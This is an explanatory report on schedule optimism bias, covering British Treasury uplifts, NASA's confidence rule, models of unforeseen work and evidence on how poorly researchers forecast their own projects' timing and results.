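An appraiser first chooses the project type. A building or civil engineering project is non-standard if it is innovative, mostly unique or especially difficult to build. The equipment and development category covers manufactured equipment, software and "leading edge projects", which Mott MacDonald defines as projects that nobody has undertaken before and that rely mainly on innovative processes or technology.

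The appraiser then starts from the upper figure and reduces it only for causes of delay that the team has shown to be under control. The Treasury gives each cause a share of the upper figure, and the appraiser gives it a mitigation factor between 0 (not managed at all) and 1 (fully managed):

adjusted uplift = upper uplift × (1 − sum of each share × its mitigation factor)

The official example is a specialist hospital that should take 28 months to build. The upper uplift for a non-standard building is 39%, which extends the schedule to 38.9 months. The hospital's managers have fully dealt with four causes of the bias: poor contractors (5%), design complexity (2%), poor information about the project (5%) and site problems (3%). Weaknesses in the business case account for another 22%, and the managers have dealt with 40% of these. Together, these steps remove 5 + 2 + 5 + 3 + 0.4 × 22 = 23.8%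 of the bias, which lowers the uplift to 39% × 0.762 = 29.7% and the schedule to 36.3 months. If the managers reduce the uplift to the lower figure of 2% by the time they sign the contract, the schedule will be 28.6 months.

The upper uplift of 54% extends a 24-month development project to about 37 months. The Treasury attributes 13% of this bias to complex contracts and 11% to poor contractors, so a team that has fully solved both problems can reduce the uplift to 41%, for a schedule of about 34 months. Innovation and technology account for another 39%, so a team that has solved every other problem would still need an uplift of 21%, for a schedule of about 29 months.

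When a building combines standard and non-standard work that can't be separated, the Treasury averages the two uplifts, weighted by duration, so a building that is 30% non-standard gets 0.3 × 39% + 0.7 × 4%, or 14.5%. The Treasury tells appraisers to treat any development work within a larger project as a separate project, so that a long stretch of routine construction doesn't hide the risk in the new technology.

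If the uplift is still high late in planning, the Treasury advises officials to withhold approval or to approve the project only with conditions, such as further research.

### The 2026 Green Book

Government departments proposing significant spending must follow HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)*, updated in February 2026. It requires appraisers to explicitly lengthen their estimated durations at the outset. They should base the adjustment on the average forecast errors of their own organisation or of similar public bodies. As they study the project's risks in more detail, they should reduce the adjustment in proportion to the risk they have prevented.

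An organisation without such evidence can use the generic percentages, which date from 2002 but were still the official fallback in mid-2026. When the Treasury's page for them, *Green Book supplementary guidance* (2013), was archived in January 2026, it listed no revision since its publication in April 2013.

Adjusting estimates by an organisation's own past errors is a simple form of reference class forecasting. If a department's past development projects took 1.3 times their estimates on average, a 24-month estimate becomes 31 months, instead of the 37 given by the generic figure. If they took 1.8 times their estimates, it becomes 43, so a department with that record would get a shorter estimate if it had no records and used the generic figure. Mott MacDonald found that departments often archived their files badly and didn't review finished projects, so many may have had to use the generic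 figure.

### Later evidence from transport

*Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* added schedules and benefits to the Department for Transport's evidence on costs. It also used more projects, with data from earlier stages of planning, so promoters no longer have to adjust early estimates using corrections measured from later ones.

The Department for Transport has published the resulting forecast curves in a workbook that is part of *TAG*, its guidance on transport analysis. A curve shows the correction needed for any chosen chance of success, whereas the Treasury's upper figure is a single average. But the department offers the workbook for additional analysis of uncertainty, so promoters can decide whether to use it. Outsiders also have trouble checking the curves. According to *Peer review of optimism bias research report*, even the reviewers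 could not repeat the analysis, because the data are confidential.

In Flyvbjerg and Budzier's newer data, the average schedule overrun for roads matches the Treasury's upper uplift for standard civil engineering, but the average for railways is almost twice the uplift for non-standard civil engineering. Part of that gap may come from measuring delays from different starting points.

A development project's schedule lengthened by 54% would have roughly a 50% chance of being long enough based on Oxford Global Projects' British computing projects, and nearly an 80% chance based on the firm's worldwide class. Because the chance depends on the reference class, planners should not assume that the Treasury's 37 months is either a P50 or a P80.

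### NASA's 70% rule

NASA's rule for large projects is to set the budget and schedule at a 70% joint confidence level, which means a 70% chance of meeting both, rather than to add a fixed percentage for each type of project. Analysts attach costs to the tasks in the schedule, estimate a range for each task, add the probability and effect of the risks they have identified, and simulate the project thousands of times. For example, if the project stays within budget in 800 of 1,000 simulations and finishes on time in 780, but does both in only 700, the joint confidence level is 70%.

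A schedule set this way usually has more than a 70% chance of being met, because some simulated projects finish on time but go over budget. If cost and duration were independent and equally likely to stay within their limits, each would need about an 84% chance (√0.7) to give a 70% chance of meeting both. If they always overran together, 70% would be enough for each. Real projects fall in between, since delays usually cost money.

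This method is weak because it takes an inside view. The simulation includes only the risks that analysts list, with the ranges they choose. A similar simulation gave Edinburgh's tram planners far too small an allowance. Three of the four NASA projects that finished during GAO's latest review missed their original baselines. If each project had independently had at least a 70% chance of meeting its baseline, the chance of three or more finishing late would have been at most about 8%. Four projects are too few to judge the rule, but delays of about three years suggest that the simulated ranges were too narrow.

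### How far to trust the British figures

The 54% uplift for development projects matters most for new technology but has the weakest support. Mott MacDonald's list contains only one traditionally procured project of this type, a ship lift at the Faslane naval base in Scotland, so the figure appears to be that project's overrun. The study's only other equipment project, a privately financed telecommunications network for the armed forces, overran by 28%. With so little data, the true average could easily be much higher or lower than 54%.

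Mott MacDonald also observed that organisations tended to abandon development projects once the overrun reached 150%. An average based on completed projects leaves out the abandoned ones. Mott MacDonald warned that projects needing new research might never deliver at all, and said in a footnote that its guidance should not be applied directly to projects with a large element of research. The Treasury doesn't repeat this warning in its own guidance, and by including "leading edge projects" it may encourage appraisers to use the 54% uplift for projects that depend heavily on research.

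All the duration figures start when the government awards the main contract. If a hospital contract is awarded a year late and the work then takes as long as planned, the recorded overrun is zero, even though the hospital opens a year late. Mott MacDonald tried to measure the whole period from business case to completion, but the starting points were too inconsistent for it to publish a result. The uplift is therefore based only on the time after the award, and applying it to a schedule that includes years of earlier planning and negotiation goes beyond the data.

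The sample's age could instead make the uplifts too high. Mott MacDonald compared its results with the Treasury's annual returns on smaller projects, in which the average overrun in works duration fell from 19.1% in 1990–91 to 8.5% in 1994–95. It used its own higher figures as a precaution, expecting well-run projects to qualify for lower uplifts.

Those reductions depend heavily on judgement. Researchers and the people they interviewed had to decide how much each cause contributed to each past delay, and appraisers have to decide how well a new project has dealt with each cause. In the official example, the managers get full credit for avoiding poor contractors because they will consider only firms that have built this type of hospital before, a step listed as costing nothing. The Treasury requires clear evidence of mitigation and says somebody independent should verify it, which helps if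 the verifier is willing to refuse a reduction.

The reductions also have a logical flaw. The upper figures are averages of real projects, whose managers presumably controlled some of their risks too. We should therefore expect a new project managed about as well as those to overrun by the full average. A reduction is justified only if the new project is managed better, but the method allows one for any risk that is under control. If managers of past hospital projects controlled their risks as well, on average, as those in the example, the right forecast would still be 38.9 months, and reducing it to 36.3 would bring back part of the optimism that the uplift was meant to remove.

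### Have the uplifts made projects more punctual?

The evidence that uplifts help is mostly about cost, and an accurate cost allowance doesn't imply an accurate schedule. According to the Department for Transport's *Rail infrastructure optimism bias covering note*, costs grew by only 7% on average across the stages of rail projects once estimates included the uplifts and contingencies then in use. The department concluded that these estimates were reasonably accurate.

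A decade after the Treasury introduced the uplifts, the National Audit Office's *Over-optimism in government projects* (2013) still described over-optimism as "endemic" and listed delays among its results. The uplifts had not solved the problem, but this finding doesn't show that they had no effect, because projects might have run even later without them and some departments may not have applied them properly.

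Simply comparing overruns before and after the rule wouldn't settle the question either, because delays reported in the Treasury's annual returns were already falling in the early 1990s. An uplift may also make a project look more punctual without making it finish sooner. If a 24-month project takes 36 months, it is a year late against the original estimate but a month early against the Treasury's adjusted estimate of 37 months. The longer estimate still helps people who depend on the finished project if they learn of it early enough to change their plans.

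A better test would be to record each project's original estimate, its uplift, the reductions claimed for mitigation and the actual duration. Auditors could then check whether projects that claimed large reductions finished closer to their original dates. The 2026 Green Book already asks organisations to measure their forecast errors, so recording the claimed reductions as well would take little extra work.

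## Why do novel projects meet delays that nobody listed?

Novel projects often run late because their plans leave out some of the work. Nobody has done the project before, so nobody knows every task it involves. Even careful estimates of the listed tasks can therefore give too short a schedule.

### Known tasks, known risks and unknown unknowns

*Management of novel projects under conditions of high uncertainty* (De Meyer, Loch and Pich, 2006) classifies uncertainty by how much a team knows in advance. A shipyard building a cruise ship knows that it must fit a restaurant and a swimming pool, but not exactly how long each will take. A Californian company levelling land for houses knew that some of the soil might be moist and take longer to settle, but not where. In both cases, planners can include the uncertainty in the schedule as a range or a probability. An unknown unknown is a task or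 obstacle that nobody listed, so the schedule has no range or probability for it.

De Meyer and colleagues' main example is Circored, the first plant to use a new process for making iron briquettes with hot hydrogen. Its builders drew up detailed lists of risks and planned a response to each. The first phase of start-up went well in February 1999, but problems then kept arising for more than a year. Most of them weren't on the lists, and the listed problems hardly ever occurred. The plant didn't reach successful operation until March 2001.

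Suppose a plan's listed tasks should take 40 weeks on average, and a supply problem has a 25% chance of adding 8 weeks. The expected total is 40 + 0.25 × 8 = 42 weeks. This estimate includes no time for unknown unknowns, so it is too low even if every figure in it is unbiased.

Surprises seldom save as much time as they add, according to *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants*, a RAND study by Merrow, Phillips and Myers (1981). When engineers find an unexpected problem in a new chemical plant, they usually have to add something, such as equipment to remove impurities or a metal that resists corrosion.

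### When each task reveals more tasks

A simple model shows how unlisted work can accumulate. Suppose a plan lists N tasks of equal length, and doing any task reveals m further tasks on average. The listed tasks reveal Nm new ones, which reveal Nm² more, and so on:

expected total work = N × (1 + m + m² + …) = N / (1 − m)

For a plan with 20 listed tasks, this gives:

| New tasks revealed per task (m) | Total work ÷ listed work | Expected number of tasks | Standard deviation |
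|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 29 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 40 | 9 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 67 | 23 |
| 0.9 | 10.0 | 200 | 134 |

The figures in the last column are based on a Poisson distribution for the number of tasks revealed, the usual choice for counts of independent events. As m rises, the total grows and becomes much harder to predict. When m reaches 1, the expected total is infinite, because each finished task adds another to the list on average.

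The same formula applies partway through a project. If m is 0.5, the expected remaining work is always twice what is on the list, so a team that relies on its list will keep underestimating the remaining work by half. The team can correct for this by recording how many new tasks its finished ones revealed. If 40 finished tasks revealed 12 new ones, m is about 0.3.

The model assumes that the team estimates listed tasks accurately, does them one at a time and must do every task it discovers, and that m stays constant. In a real project, m may fall as the team answers the main questions, or jump when a new stage begins, as it seems to have done at Circored. The team can also work on tasks in parallel or drop part of the goal. The multipliers illustrate how delays can grow, but a planner would need data on m before applying them.

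Shape of Code's *The Norden-Rayleigh model* (2024) describes two older models of how problems emerge during a project. Peter Norden, who studied hardware projects at IBM from 1956 to 1964, modeled the discovery of new problems as random, like device failures. In 1980, F. N. Parr proposed that the work waiting to be done grows with the work already done, because solving one problem uncovers others. Both models fit staffing records from large projects reasonably well. But Norden's model works only after staffing has peaked, usually about halfway through the project, so it can't correct an initial estimate.

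### Why a fair median can give a late average

A task estimated at 10 weeks can finish 20 weeks late but not 20 weeks early. The lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of duration follows a bell curve, captures this asymmetry. It arises when many independent influences multiply, for example when one surprise lengthens the work by 20% and another by 50%. If the median is equal to the estimate, taking twice as long is as likely as taking half as long. The mean is higher than the median:

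mean / median = exp(σ² / 2)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of duration. The ratio is 1.13 when σ is 0.5 and 1.65 when σ is 1.

In *Why software projects take longer than you think*, the software developer Erik Bernhardsson used this model to explain why programmers can guess the median fairly well and still be late on average. The model also implies that the most uncertain task can matter more than the longest. Suppose a plan has three tasks, each with a median of one week, and their σ values are 0.5, 1 and 2. Their means are 1.13, 1.65 and 7.39 weeks, so the expected total is about 10 weeks instead of three. The most uncertain task accounts for nearly three quarters of that total.

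Bernhardsson's data contained more extreme delays than a single lognormal curve predicts. When he let σ vary between tasks, the fitted curve had an infinite mean, which he took as a sign that some tasks are practically impossible. But that result depends on extending the curve far beyond the delays in one dataset he found online, so it is weak evidence about software in general.

Better evidence on research and development comes from *IR&D Project Data and Theories of R&D Investment* (Lichtenberg, 1988), a working paper of the US National Bureau of Economic Research. It analysed 4,294 completed projects that American defence contractors had started on their own initiative. Most were small, typically lasting about 1.4 years and employing one professional. Their durations were close to lognormal, but that alone doesn't show that they were forecast badly, since projects of very different sizes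 would have skewed durations even if every forecast were perfect.

Lichtenberg also compared expected with actual durations for nearly 1,700 projects. The standard deviation of the logarithm of the ratio of actual to expected duration was 0.57 for basic research and 0.48 for development, about twice the figure for the ten weapon systems in RAND's 1962 study. If these errors are also lognormal, the mean ratio is 1.18 times the median for basic research and 1.12 times for development, and the 80th percentile is about 1.6 times the median for basic research and 1.5 times for development. The basic research figures come from only 41 projects. Lichtenberg didn't report the average error, so we can tell how uncertain the forecasts were but not whether they were optimistic.

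When project durations follow a lognormal distribution, an overdue project is not necessarily close to completion. The chance that a development project would finish in the next period rose until the project was about a year and a half old and then fell, probably because the easy projects had finished by then, leaving the hard ones.

### What RAND found in 44 process plants

Merrow and colleagues collected data from 34 companies on 44 plants, most of which used some technology that was new at commercial scale. They analyzed 106 cost estimates for 40 of the plants. Estimates made during early research averaged 49% of the final cost. The average rose to 78% once the company had defined the project, and to 93% when engineering was nearly complete.

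Companies often blamed inflation, new regulations, strikes or bad weather. Merrow and colleagues found that these outside causes and changes in what the plant was meant to produce together explained only about a quarter of the shortfall. They removed these effects and looked for what explained the rest.

Estimates fell short of final costs mainly because of new technology and incomplete project definition, meaning that the estimators knew little about the actual site or had done little engineering. Each additional 10% of a plant's cost that went on unproven technology lowered the estimate, as a share of the final cost, by about three percentage points. Each step towards poorer definition, on a scale from 2 to 8, lowered that share by four points, or by more than six if the process was still in research and development.

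For example, the RAND equation predicts that the estimate will cover 45% of the final cost for an otherwise average plant with half its cost in new technology, a process still under development and a definition score of 7. It predicts 93% for a similar plant with no new technology, a proven process and a definition score of 3. Technological maturity affected weapon programmes in much the same way.

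The equation explained 83% of the variation in the estimates' accuracy and predicted it to within 15 percentage points for 100 of the 106. It would probably do less well on new plants, because the researchers chose its variables after trying many on the same data. Hindsight may also have influenced one variable, the engineers' own rating of how much trouble they had with impurities. There is strong evidence that novelty and poor definition make estimates too low, but the exact coefficients are less reliable and apply only to costs.

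### Rework and faults found late

Rework is work that a team has to redo because of something it learned later. It takes longest when a fault stays hidden until the end. In the RAND plants, design errors rarely delayed construction and usually appeared only at start-up, after the whole plant was built. Companies planned about three and a half months for start-up on average, but it took seven. The great majority of plants finished start-up within four months, so a few very long delays must have raised the average. After six months of operation, 22 of 43 plants were still producing less than 85% of their intended output.

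At Circored, each repair took days, because engineers had to cool the plant and remove the explosive hydrogen first, then heat everything up again afterwards. They also couldn't find all the faults at once, because each fault stopped the process before it could reach the next. Rushing the early stages doesn't seem to help. Merrow and colleagues report that several of the plants with the longest schedule overruns had been rushed at the beginning.

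Rework can also spread from one task to another. *Performance Variability and Project Dynamics* (Huberman and Wilkinson, 2018) illustrates this with an imaginary program made of three parts. If the parts didn't affect each other, a week's work would leave 65%, 60% and 70% of the work on them unfinished. But each change creates work on the other parts, so the team has 90%, 97% and 84% left. When these effects vary enough from week to week, finishing times in the model become lognormal, with some projects taking far longer than average. Dividing the work into modules that seldom affect each other reduces the problem.

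Construction records also suggest that delays spread widely. *Activity networks determine project performance* (Vazquez, Pozzana and colleagues, 2022) studied the task schedules of 77 real projects. Managers usually watch the critical path, the chain of tasks that determines the finish date. But as projects grow, the critical path makes up a smaller share of all tasks, and delays spread through the whole network. *Local network growth* (2026) argues that delays stay local below a certain threshold and can affect the entire project above it.

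Formulas for the size of such delays are less convincing. Vazquez (2023), in *Emerge of scaling in project schedules*, found that delays to individual construction tasks are close to lognormal and used this to derive a distribution for whole projects. The resulting formula gave two projects a 95% chance of finishing more than about 42 and 13 years late, respectively. Even large dams run only 27 months late on average, so the formula probably leaves out something important, such as managers stepping in when a task goes badly wrong.

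### Learning along the way, or trying several approaches at once

*On Uncertainty, Ambiguity, and Complexity in Project Management* (Pich, Loch and De Meyer, 2002) presents a mathematical model of projects in which the team may not know all the effects of its actions. A team that expects unknown unknowns can revise its plan as it learns, or try several approaches in parallel and keep the best. In their later paper, De Meyer and colleagues call these two responses learning and selectionism.

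What a team learns may change the project's goal as well as its plan. Ihrpreis.de, a German company founded in 1999 to let customers name their own prices, ended up developing a search engine for travel agents. One investor compared this to funding a sausage factory and getting fighter planes. De Meyer and colleagues recommend judging such projects by what the team has learned, because the percentage of planned tasks completed means little once the plan has changed. This approach is sensible, but it makes delay harder to measure.

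Parallel attempts save the most time when durations are very uncertain. If one attempt has a lognormal duration with a median of two years and a σ of 1, the fastest of three independent attempts has a median of about 11 months. With a σ of 0.5, that median is 16 months. The team has to pay for all three attempts, and it saves less time if they all run into the same hidden obstacle.

The choice between parallel trials and learning depends partly on what the trials cost and what they can reveal. Building several prototypes of an airliner makes little sense, but a broadcaster can cheaply try out several programmes. *Selectionism and Learning in Projects with Complexity and Unforeseeable Uncertainty* describes simulations in which more complex problems normally justified more parallel trials. When important factors were unforeseeable, the best number of trials could fall, because each one became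 less informative. Learning was the better choice if the team couldn't test its work in realistic conditions. De Meyer and colleagues therefore suggest learning first and starting parallel attempts once the team understands the problem better. This advice is plausible, but case studies and simulations can't show how much time it would save in practice.

### How unforeseeable are unknown unknowns?

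Some unknown unknowns are known to people outside the team. Merrow and colleagues give examples of what people say after a plant fails, such as "Everybody knows that stuff turns into concrete." An outside expert might have put that problem on the list. But hindsight makes problems look more obvious than they were, and Merrow and colleagues think no analysis would find every problem.

A team can know where surprises are likely without knowing what they will be. De Meyer and colleagues advise teams to mark the parts of a project where their knowledge has gaps and to expect unlisted problems there. The Circored team could have marked the whole start-up at full temperature and pressure, since nobody had run the process at that scale.

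Planners can estimate the average effect of unknown unknowns more easily than they can foresee any single one, just as an insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down without knowing which. They can base this estimate on past overruns. If newly revealed tasks had caused all the delay in RAND's ten weapon systems, whose mean overrun ratio was 1.54, those tasks would have taken up about 35% of the actual time (m = 1 − 1/1.54 ≈ 0.35).

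The process plants show that forecasters can sometimes do better than a single average. The standard deviation of the estimates' accuracy was 19 percentage points, but it fell to about 8 after the RAND equation adjusted for novelty, project definition and the other factors. So part of the apparently random variation came from factors that companies could mostly have known early on.

However, the most novel projects have the fewest past projects to compare with. The same error in m also throws off the estimate by more when m is higher. A team that believes m is 0.3 when it is really 0.4 will underestimate the total work by 14%, but a team that believes m is 0.8 when it is really 0.9 will underestimate it by half.

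## How well do scientists predict the course of their own projects?

Scientists who led clinical trials put their chance of finishing on time at 72% on average, but only 13% of the trials did. These figures come from *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* (Benjamin, Hey and colleagues, 2022). The trial leaders' forecasts were clearly too optimistic. Lichtenberg's earlier records from defence contractors showed how widely research durations scatter around their forecasts, but not whether those forecasts were too optimistic.

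### Forecasts from 740 trial leaders

Every month from September 2013 to April 2017, the researchers searched ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register, for new trials that had not yet begun recruiting patients. They emailed a short survey to the principal investigators (the scientists in charge) of 4,443 trials within about six and a half months of registration, and 740 replied. Nobody was paid for taking part or for being accurate.

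Each investigator gave the probability that the trial would close by the date first entered in the register, that it would recruit as many patients as planned, and that it would find a statistically significant benefit on its primary outcome, the main measure of whether the treatment works. The researchers stopped collecting data in June 2019, when about 100 trials had reported a primary outcome.

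| Event | Trials | Mean forecast | How often it happened | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing on time | 536 | 72.2% | 13.4% | 0.52 |
| Full recruitment | 281 | 78.8% | 42.7% | 0.38 |
| Positive primary outcome | 104 | 59.6% | 43.3% | 0.25 |

The Brier score in the last column is the average squared error of a probability:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who forecasts 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. The investigators did no better than that on the primary outcome, and their score on timing was twice as bad. Always forecasting 27.3%, the share of trials in the wider register that closed on time, would have scored 0.14.

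Most of the error in the timing forecasts comes from bias. The squared gap between the average forecast and the actual frequency is 0.588², or 0.35, which is two thirds of the score of 0.52. For the primary outcome, it is 0.03 out of 0.25. Lowering every forecast by the average error would therefore have made the timing forecasts much more accurate but barely improved those for the primary outcome.

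The investigators also had little idea which trials would close on time. Of those who thought their own trial more likely than not to do so, 14% were right, almost the same as the on-time rate for all trials. In random pairs of one on-time trial and one late trial, the on-time trial had the higher forecast about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The equivalent figure for the primary outcome was 76%, so investigators did know something about whether their treatments would work.

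### Why were they so much more optimistic about timing?

On average, the forecasts were too high by 59 percentage points for timing and 16 for the primary outcome. One possible reason for the difference is that doctors are supposed to begin a trial only when the medical community is uncertain which treatment is better, a norm that doesn't apply to finishing dates. Many investigators gave exactly 50% for the primary outcome, perhaps because they thought they ought to be uncertain.

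The comparison is imperfect because the 104 trials with results had reported quickly and were larger and at a later stage than the rest. When Benjamin and colleagues looked only at these trials, the forecasts of recruitment and timing were somewhat more accurate.

Trial plans are also optimistic about results. *Optimism Bias in Contemporary National Clinical Trial Network Phase 3 Trials* (Zakeri, Noticewala and colleagues) compared expected with observed benefits in 81 American cancer trials published between 2007 and 2017. It used the hazard ratio, the rate of deaths or other bad events under the new treatment divided by the rate under the old one. The observed ratio was typically 1.26 times the planned one. A trial that expected a ratio of 0.70, or a 30% lower rate of bad events, would typically have found about 0.88, or a 12% lower rate. But investigators may not have believed the figures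 in their plans. A team that can recruit only a few patients has a reason to assume a large effect, because a small trial can't reliably detect a small effect.

### How far can we trust the trial figures?

Only 16.7% of the investigators replied. A random sample of 100 who didn't reply had similar publication records and ran similar trials, though more of their trials concerned cancer (43%, against 32% in the timing sample). The similarity is mildly reassuring, but it can't show whether those who didn't reply were equally optimistic.

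The early cut-off may have made the trials look less punctual than they were. The timing figure of 13.4% covers only trials that were due to close before the analysis, so it includes a two-year trial that ran late but leaves out a seven-year trial that later closed on time. If short schedules are more often unrealistic, this figure is too low. The wider rate of 27.3% is likely too high, because it covers the 7,327 trials from the same period that had closed by December 2019 and leaves out those still running, many of which were probably late already. The true rate may well lie between the two figures, and both are far below 72%.

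The study treats a trial that closed one day late the same as one that closed three years late, which is a more serious limit for anyone planning research. It shows that investigators were far too confident in their dates, but it gives no overrun ratio that planners could use to calculate a correction factor.

### Grant extensions and doctorates

*What influences recruitment to randomised controlled trials?* examined 114 trials that recruited patients between 1994 and 2002 with money from two British public funders. Only 31% reached their original recruitment target, and 53% received an extension. Some trials that run short of time stop with fewer patients instead of extending, so the extension rate probably understates how many schedules were unrealistic.

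Recruitment seems to have improved. *What statistical methods are more appropriate for predicting recruitment* cites a review of 379 British trials published between 1997 and 2020, of which 37% missed their target. Easier targets may explain part of the improvement, since 20% had to lower theirs.

Doctorates give a rough overrun ratio for research lasting several years. Van de Schoot, Yerkes and colleagues studied delays among Dutch doctoral candidates in *What Took Them So Long?* (2013). Van de Schoot told Erasmus Magazine that nearly all the candidates fell behind schedule and that they took ten months longer than planned on average. On a four-year project, that is a ratio of 58/48, or 1.21. PNN, the Dutch network of doctoral candidates, reports a similar overrun in *Four-Year Contract, Five+ Years of Work* (2025), with candidates taking five years on average on contracts that mostly last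 four.

However, those four years are the length of a standard contract, and candidates may privately expect to need longer. The figures are better evidence about the universities than about the candidates, because the universities still offer four-year contracts after what PNN describes as thirty years of failed attempts to reduce delays. The figures also leave out candidates who gave up.

### Industrial research and development

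The best figures on how late research and development projects run come from companies. *How Common Is Cost Overrun and Cost Growth?* summarises a study of two American drug companies, led by the economist Edwin Mansfield, and a later survey of Swedish engineering companies:

| Projects | Number | Average cost overrun | Average schedule overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug company A, alternative dosage forms | 29 | 51% | 33% |
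| Drug company A, compounded products | 29 | 70% | 60% |
| Drug company A, new chemical entities | 17 | 125% | 89% |
| Drug company B, product improvements | 33 | 41% | 164% |
| Drug company B, new products | 36 | 175% | 224% |
| 54 Swedish engineering companies | 91 | 80% | 60% |

At both drug companies, more novel projects had larger overruns, but overruns differed more between the companies than between types of project. Even company B's product improvements took 2.6 times as long as estimated, while company A's new chemical entities took 1.9 times as long. A planner at either company would have done better to use that company's record than an industry average. The drug projects date from 1950 to 1967. The averages don't show whether most projects were late or a few were extremely late.

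Meadows and Marquis (1968), in *Characteristics and Implications of Forecasting Errors in the Selection of R&D Projects*, studied 144 projects in five industrial laboratories. They took forecasts of cost and the chance of success from the form managers had used to approve each project, and compared them with the company's accounts and the project leader's judgment of whether the project had succeeded. The forecasts did not cover duration.

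Initial cost estimates explained at most 25% of the variation in actual costs. In one chemical laboratory, 38% of projects stayed within their estimate and 75% cost no more than 2.4 times as much. Meadows and Marquis suggested that the laboratory's director use this record to judge new projects. A project estimated at $10,000 would then have a 25% chance of costing more than $24,000. This is essentially reference class forecasting, proposed nine years before Kahneman and Tversky's report.

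The same laboratory's projects cost 2.2 times their estimates on average when the idea came from its own staff, but only 1.27 times when it came from a customer. Meadows and Marquis thought customers mostly wanted small changes to existing products, while scientists suggested harder problems. Scientists may also have been more optimistic about their own ideas, and the effects of these two explanations can't be separated with the data.

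Failed projects overran their budgets by more than commercially successful ones, so a record of successes alone would understate overruns. The managers' estimates of the chance of technical success were little help in predicting which projects would fail. Thomas (1971), in *Some Evidence on the Accuracy of Forecasts for R & D Projects*, noted that the limited evidence then available on industrial forecasts suggested cost estimates were extremely inaccurate.

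### A log of 559 research tasks

Two postdoctoral researchers, four graduate students and two undergraduates in astrophysics kept a rare record of both working hours and calendar time. They met weekly to list what they would finish that week and how many hours each task would take. Brauer (2021), in the light-hearted *"I'll Finish It This Week" And Other Lies*, analysed the 559 tasks they logged over nine months.

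The group finished 53% of its tasks in the planned week. The tasks took 1.7 times the expected hours on average, with a median of 1.4. Coding and writing were the least predictable, and three of these tasks took more than ten times the expected hours. By contrast, the group almost always finished problem sets and volunteer work on time, probably because those tasks had outside deadlines.

The extra hours explained only part of the calendar delays. Coding tasks took 2.8 weeks on average and writing tasks 3.4, although the group had planned to finish each within a week. The group probably spent much of that time on other work. A researcher who corrects only the expected hours will therefore still promise dates that are too early.

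Seniority made little difference, since people at all three career levels typically needed about 1.4 times the hours they expected. Undergraduates were the most likely to finish in the planned week, but they had more coursework with short deadlines. Practice did not help much either. The four people who took part throughout finished 47% of their tasks in the planned week during the first three months, 59% during the next three and 51% during the last three, though their estimates of hours improved slightly.

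When the log ended, 96 tasks had no completion date, and about half of these were coding tasks. The average delays exclude all 96 and are therefore too short. The log covers eight volunteers during a pandemic, and their tasks lasted hours or days, so we can't use it to predict how late a five-year research programme will run.

### Forecasting one's own results

Machine-learning researchers are similarly overconfident about their papers. In *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) surveyed authors who had submitted papers to NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine-learning conference. They reminded the authors that the conference had accepted about 21% of papers over the previous four years, then asked how likely their own papers were to be accepted. The median of the 9,907 answers was 70%, but the conference accepted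 25.8% of papers.

Forecasts of up to 35% were fairly accurate, but above that level a higher forecast did not mean a better chance of acceptance. The average Brier score was 0.40 for men and 0.44 for women. If everyone had repeated the 21% base rate they had just read, the score would have been about 0.20. As in Buehler and colleagues' computer exercise, knowing the base rate helped little when people weren't made to connect it to the case they were forecasting.

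AI systems that carry out research show a similar bias. In *The Little Scientist* (2026), AI agents wrote algorithms and predicted a range for each one's test score. The study tested five versions of the set-up, and 32–61% of scores fell within the predicted range, depending on the version. In four of the versions, most of the scores outside the range were below it. The predictions didn't improve during a run, although the agents had a record of their earlier predictions.

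### Would an outsider forecast better?

People may be better at judging the limits of their knowledge when the project isn't their own. *SciPredict* (2026) asked experts to predict the results of other scientists' experiments and to say how feasible each prediction was. They were right on 80% of the questions they considered most feasible to predict and 5% of those they considered least feasible. But investigators face different questions about their own projects, so this difference doesn't prove that running a project causes the optimism. An earlier study of neurology trials, which Benjamin and colleagues cite, did not find co-investigators more optimistic about the treatment than independent experts were.

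Outsiders can also be too optimistic. In *Crowds Believe in You*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed 6,150 online prediction markets in which people asked, for example, whether they would finish a thesis draft by Friday, and other users bet on the answer. Final prices implied that 49.4% of the outcomes would happen, and 45.0% did. Markets about outside events were off by only 0.9 percentage points. The overestimate appeared even where the person never traded, so it didn't come only from people betting on themselves.

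The error is small compared with the trial investigators', and most of these people weren't researchers. The study still suggests that asking a colleague for a forecast isn't enough to get an outside view. Traders often knew the person's goal but little about their progress, and the person's own trades accounted for 38% of the price movement towards the correct answer. An outside reviewer needs both the team's past record and an honest account of how the work is going.

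### Is optimism good for research?

In *The Research Optimist's Defense*, Benjamin and Kimmelman (2016) examined five arguments that clinical researchers' optimism is harmless or even useful. They found some merit in each, but concluded that none removes the moral concern about a whole research community being unrealistically optimistic. The later trial data help to test these arguments.

Benjamin and Kimmelman use "agnosticism" to mean the view that nobody can assess optimism objectively. That is fair for a single project, since a trial with a 90% chance of closing on time will sometimes be late. It doesn't hold for 536 trials, because we can compare the average forecast with the share that closed on time.

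A related sceptical argument is that researchers aren't used to thinking in probabilities, so their answers are hard to interpret. Nearly all the investigators' forecasts were multiples of five, which suggests that they were rough estimates. But the investigators also missed the great majority of the closing dates in the register, and we can tell that those dates were too early without interpreting any probabilities.

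Contrarians argue that unrealistic optimism does good because it may motivate people to work hard, or to start difficult projects that a realist would avoid, as Hirschman believed of development projects. Wilson and VanderWeele (2024) add in *Rational Optimism* that optimism can be rational when it rests on facts about a person's resources and ability to act. For example, a team that can hire more staff when work falls behind has good reason to expect a better result than a team that can't.

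However, the trial results already include any extra effort that optimism produced, and most trials still closed late. Optimism can also slow the work. Meadows and Marquis describe a computer simulation of a development project that needed at least 36 months. A 50% error in the initial estimate of the work stretched the project to 58 months, and underestimates caused longer delays than overestimates. Managers who discover a shortfall late have to move engineers from other projects, and the newcomers need time to learn the work.

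This optimism may also harm other people. Patients who join a trial that never recruits enough participants take on risks for little scientific gain. But none of these studies compared optimistic and realistic investigators running similar trials, so we don't know how much effort would be lost if researchers became more realistic.

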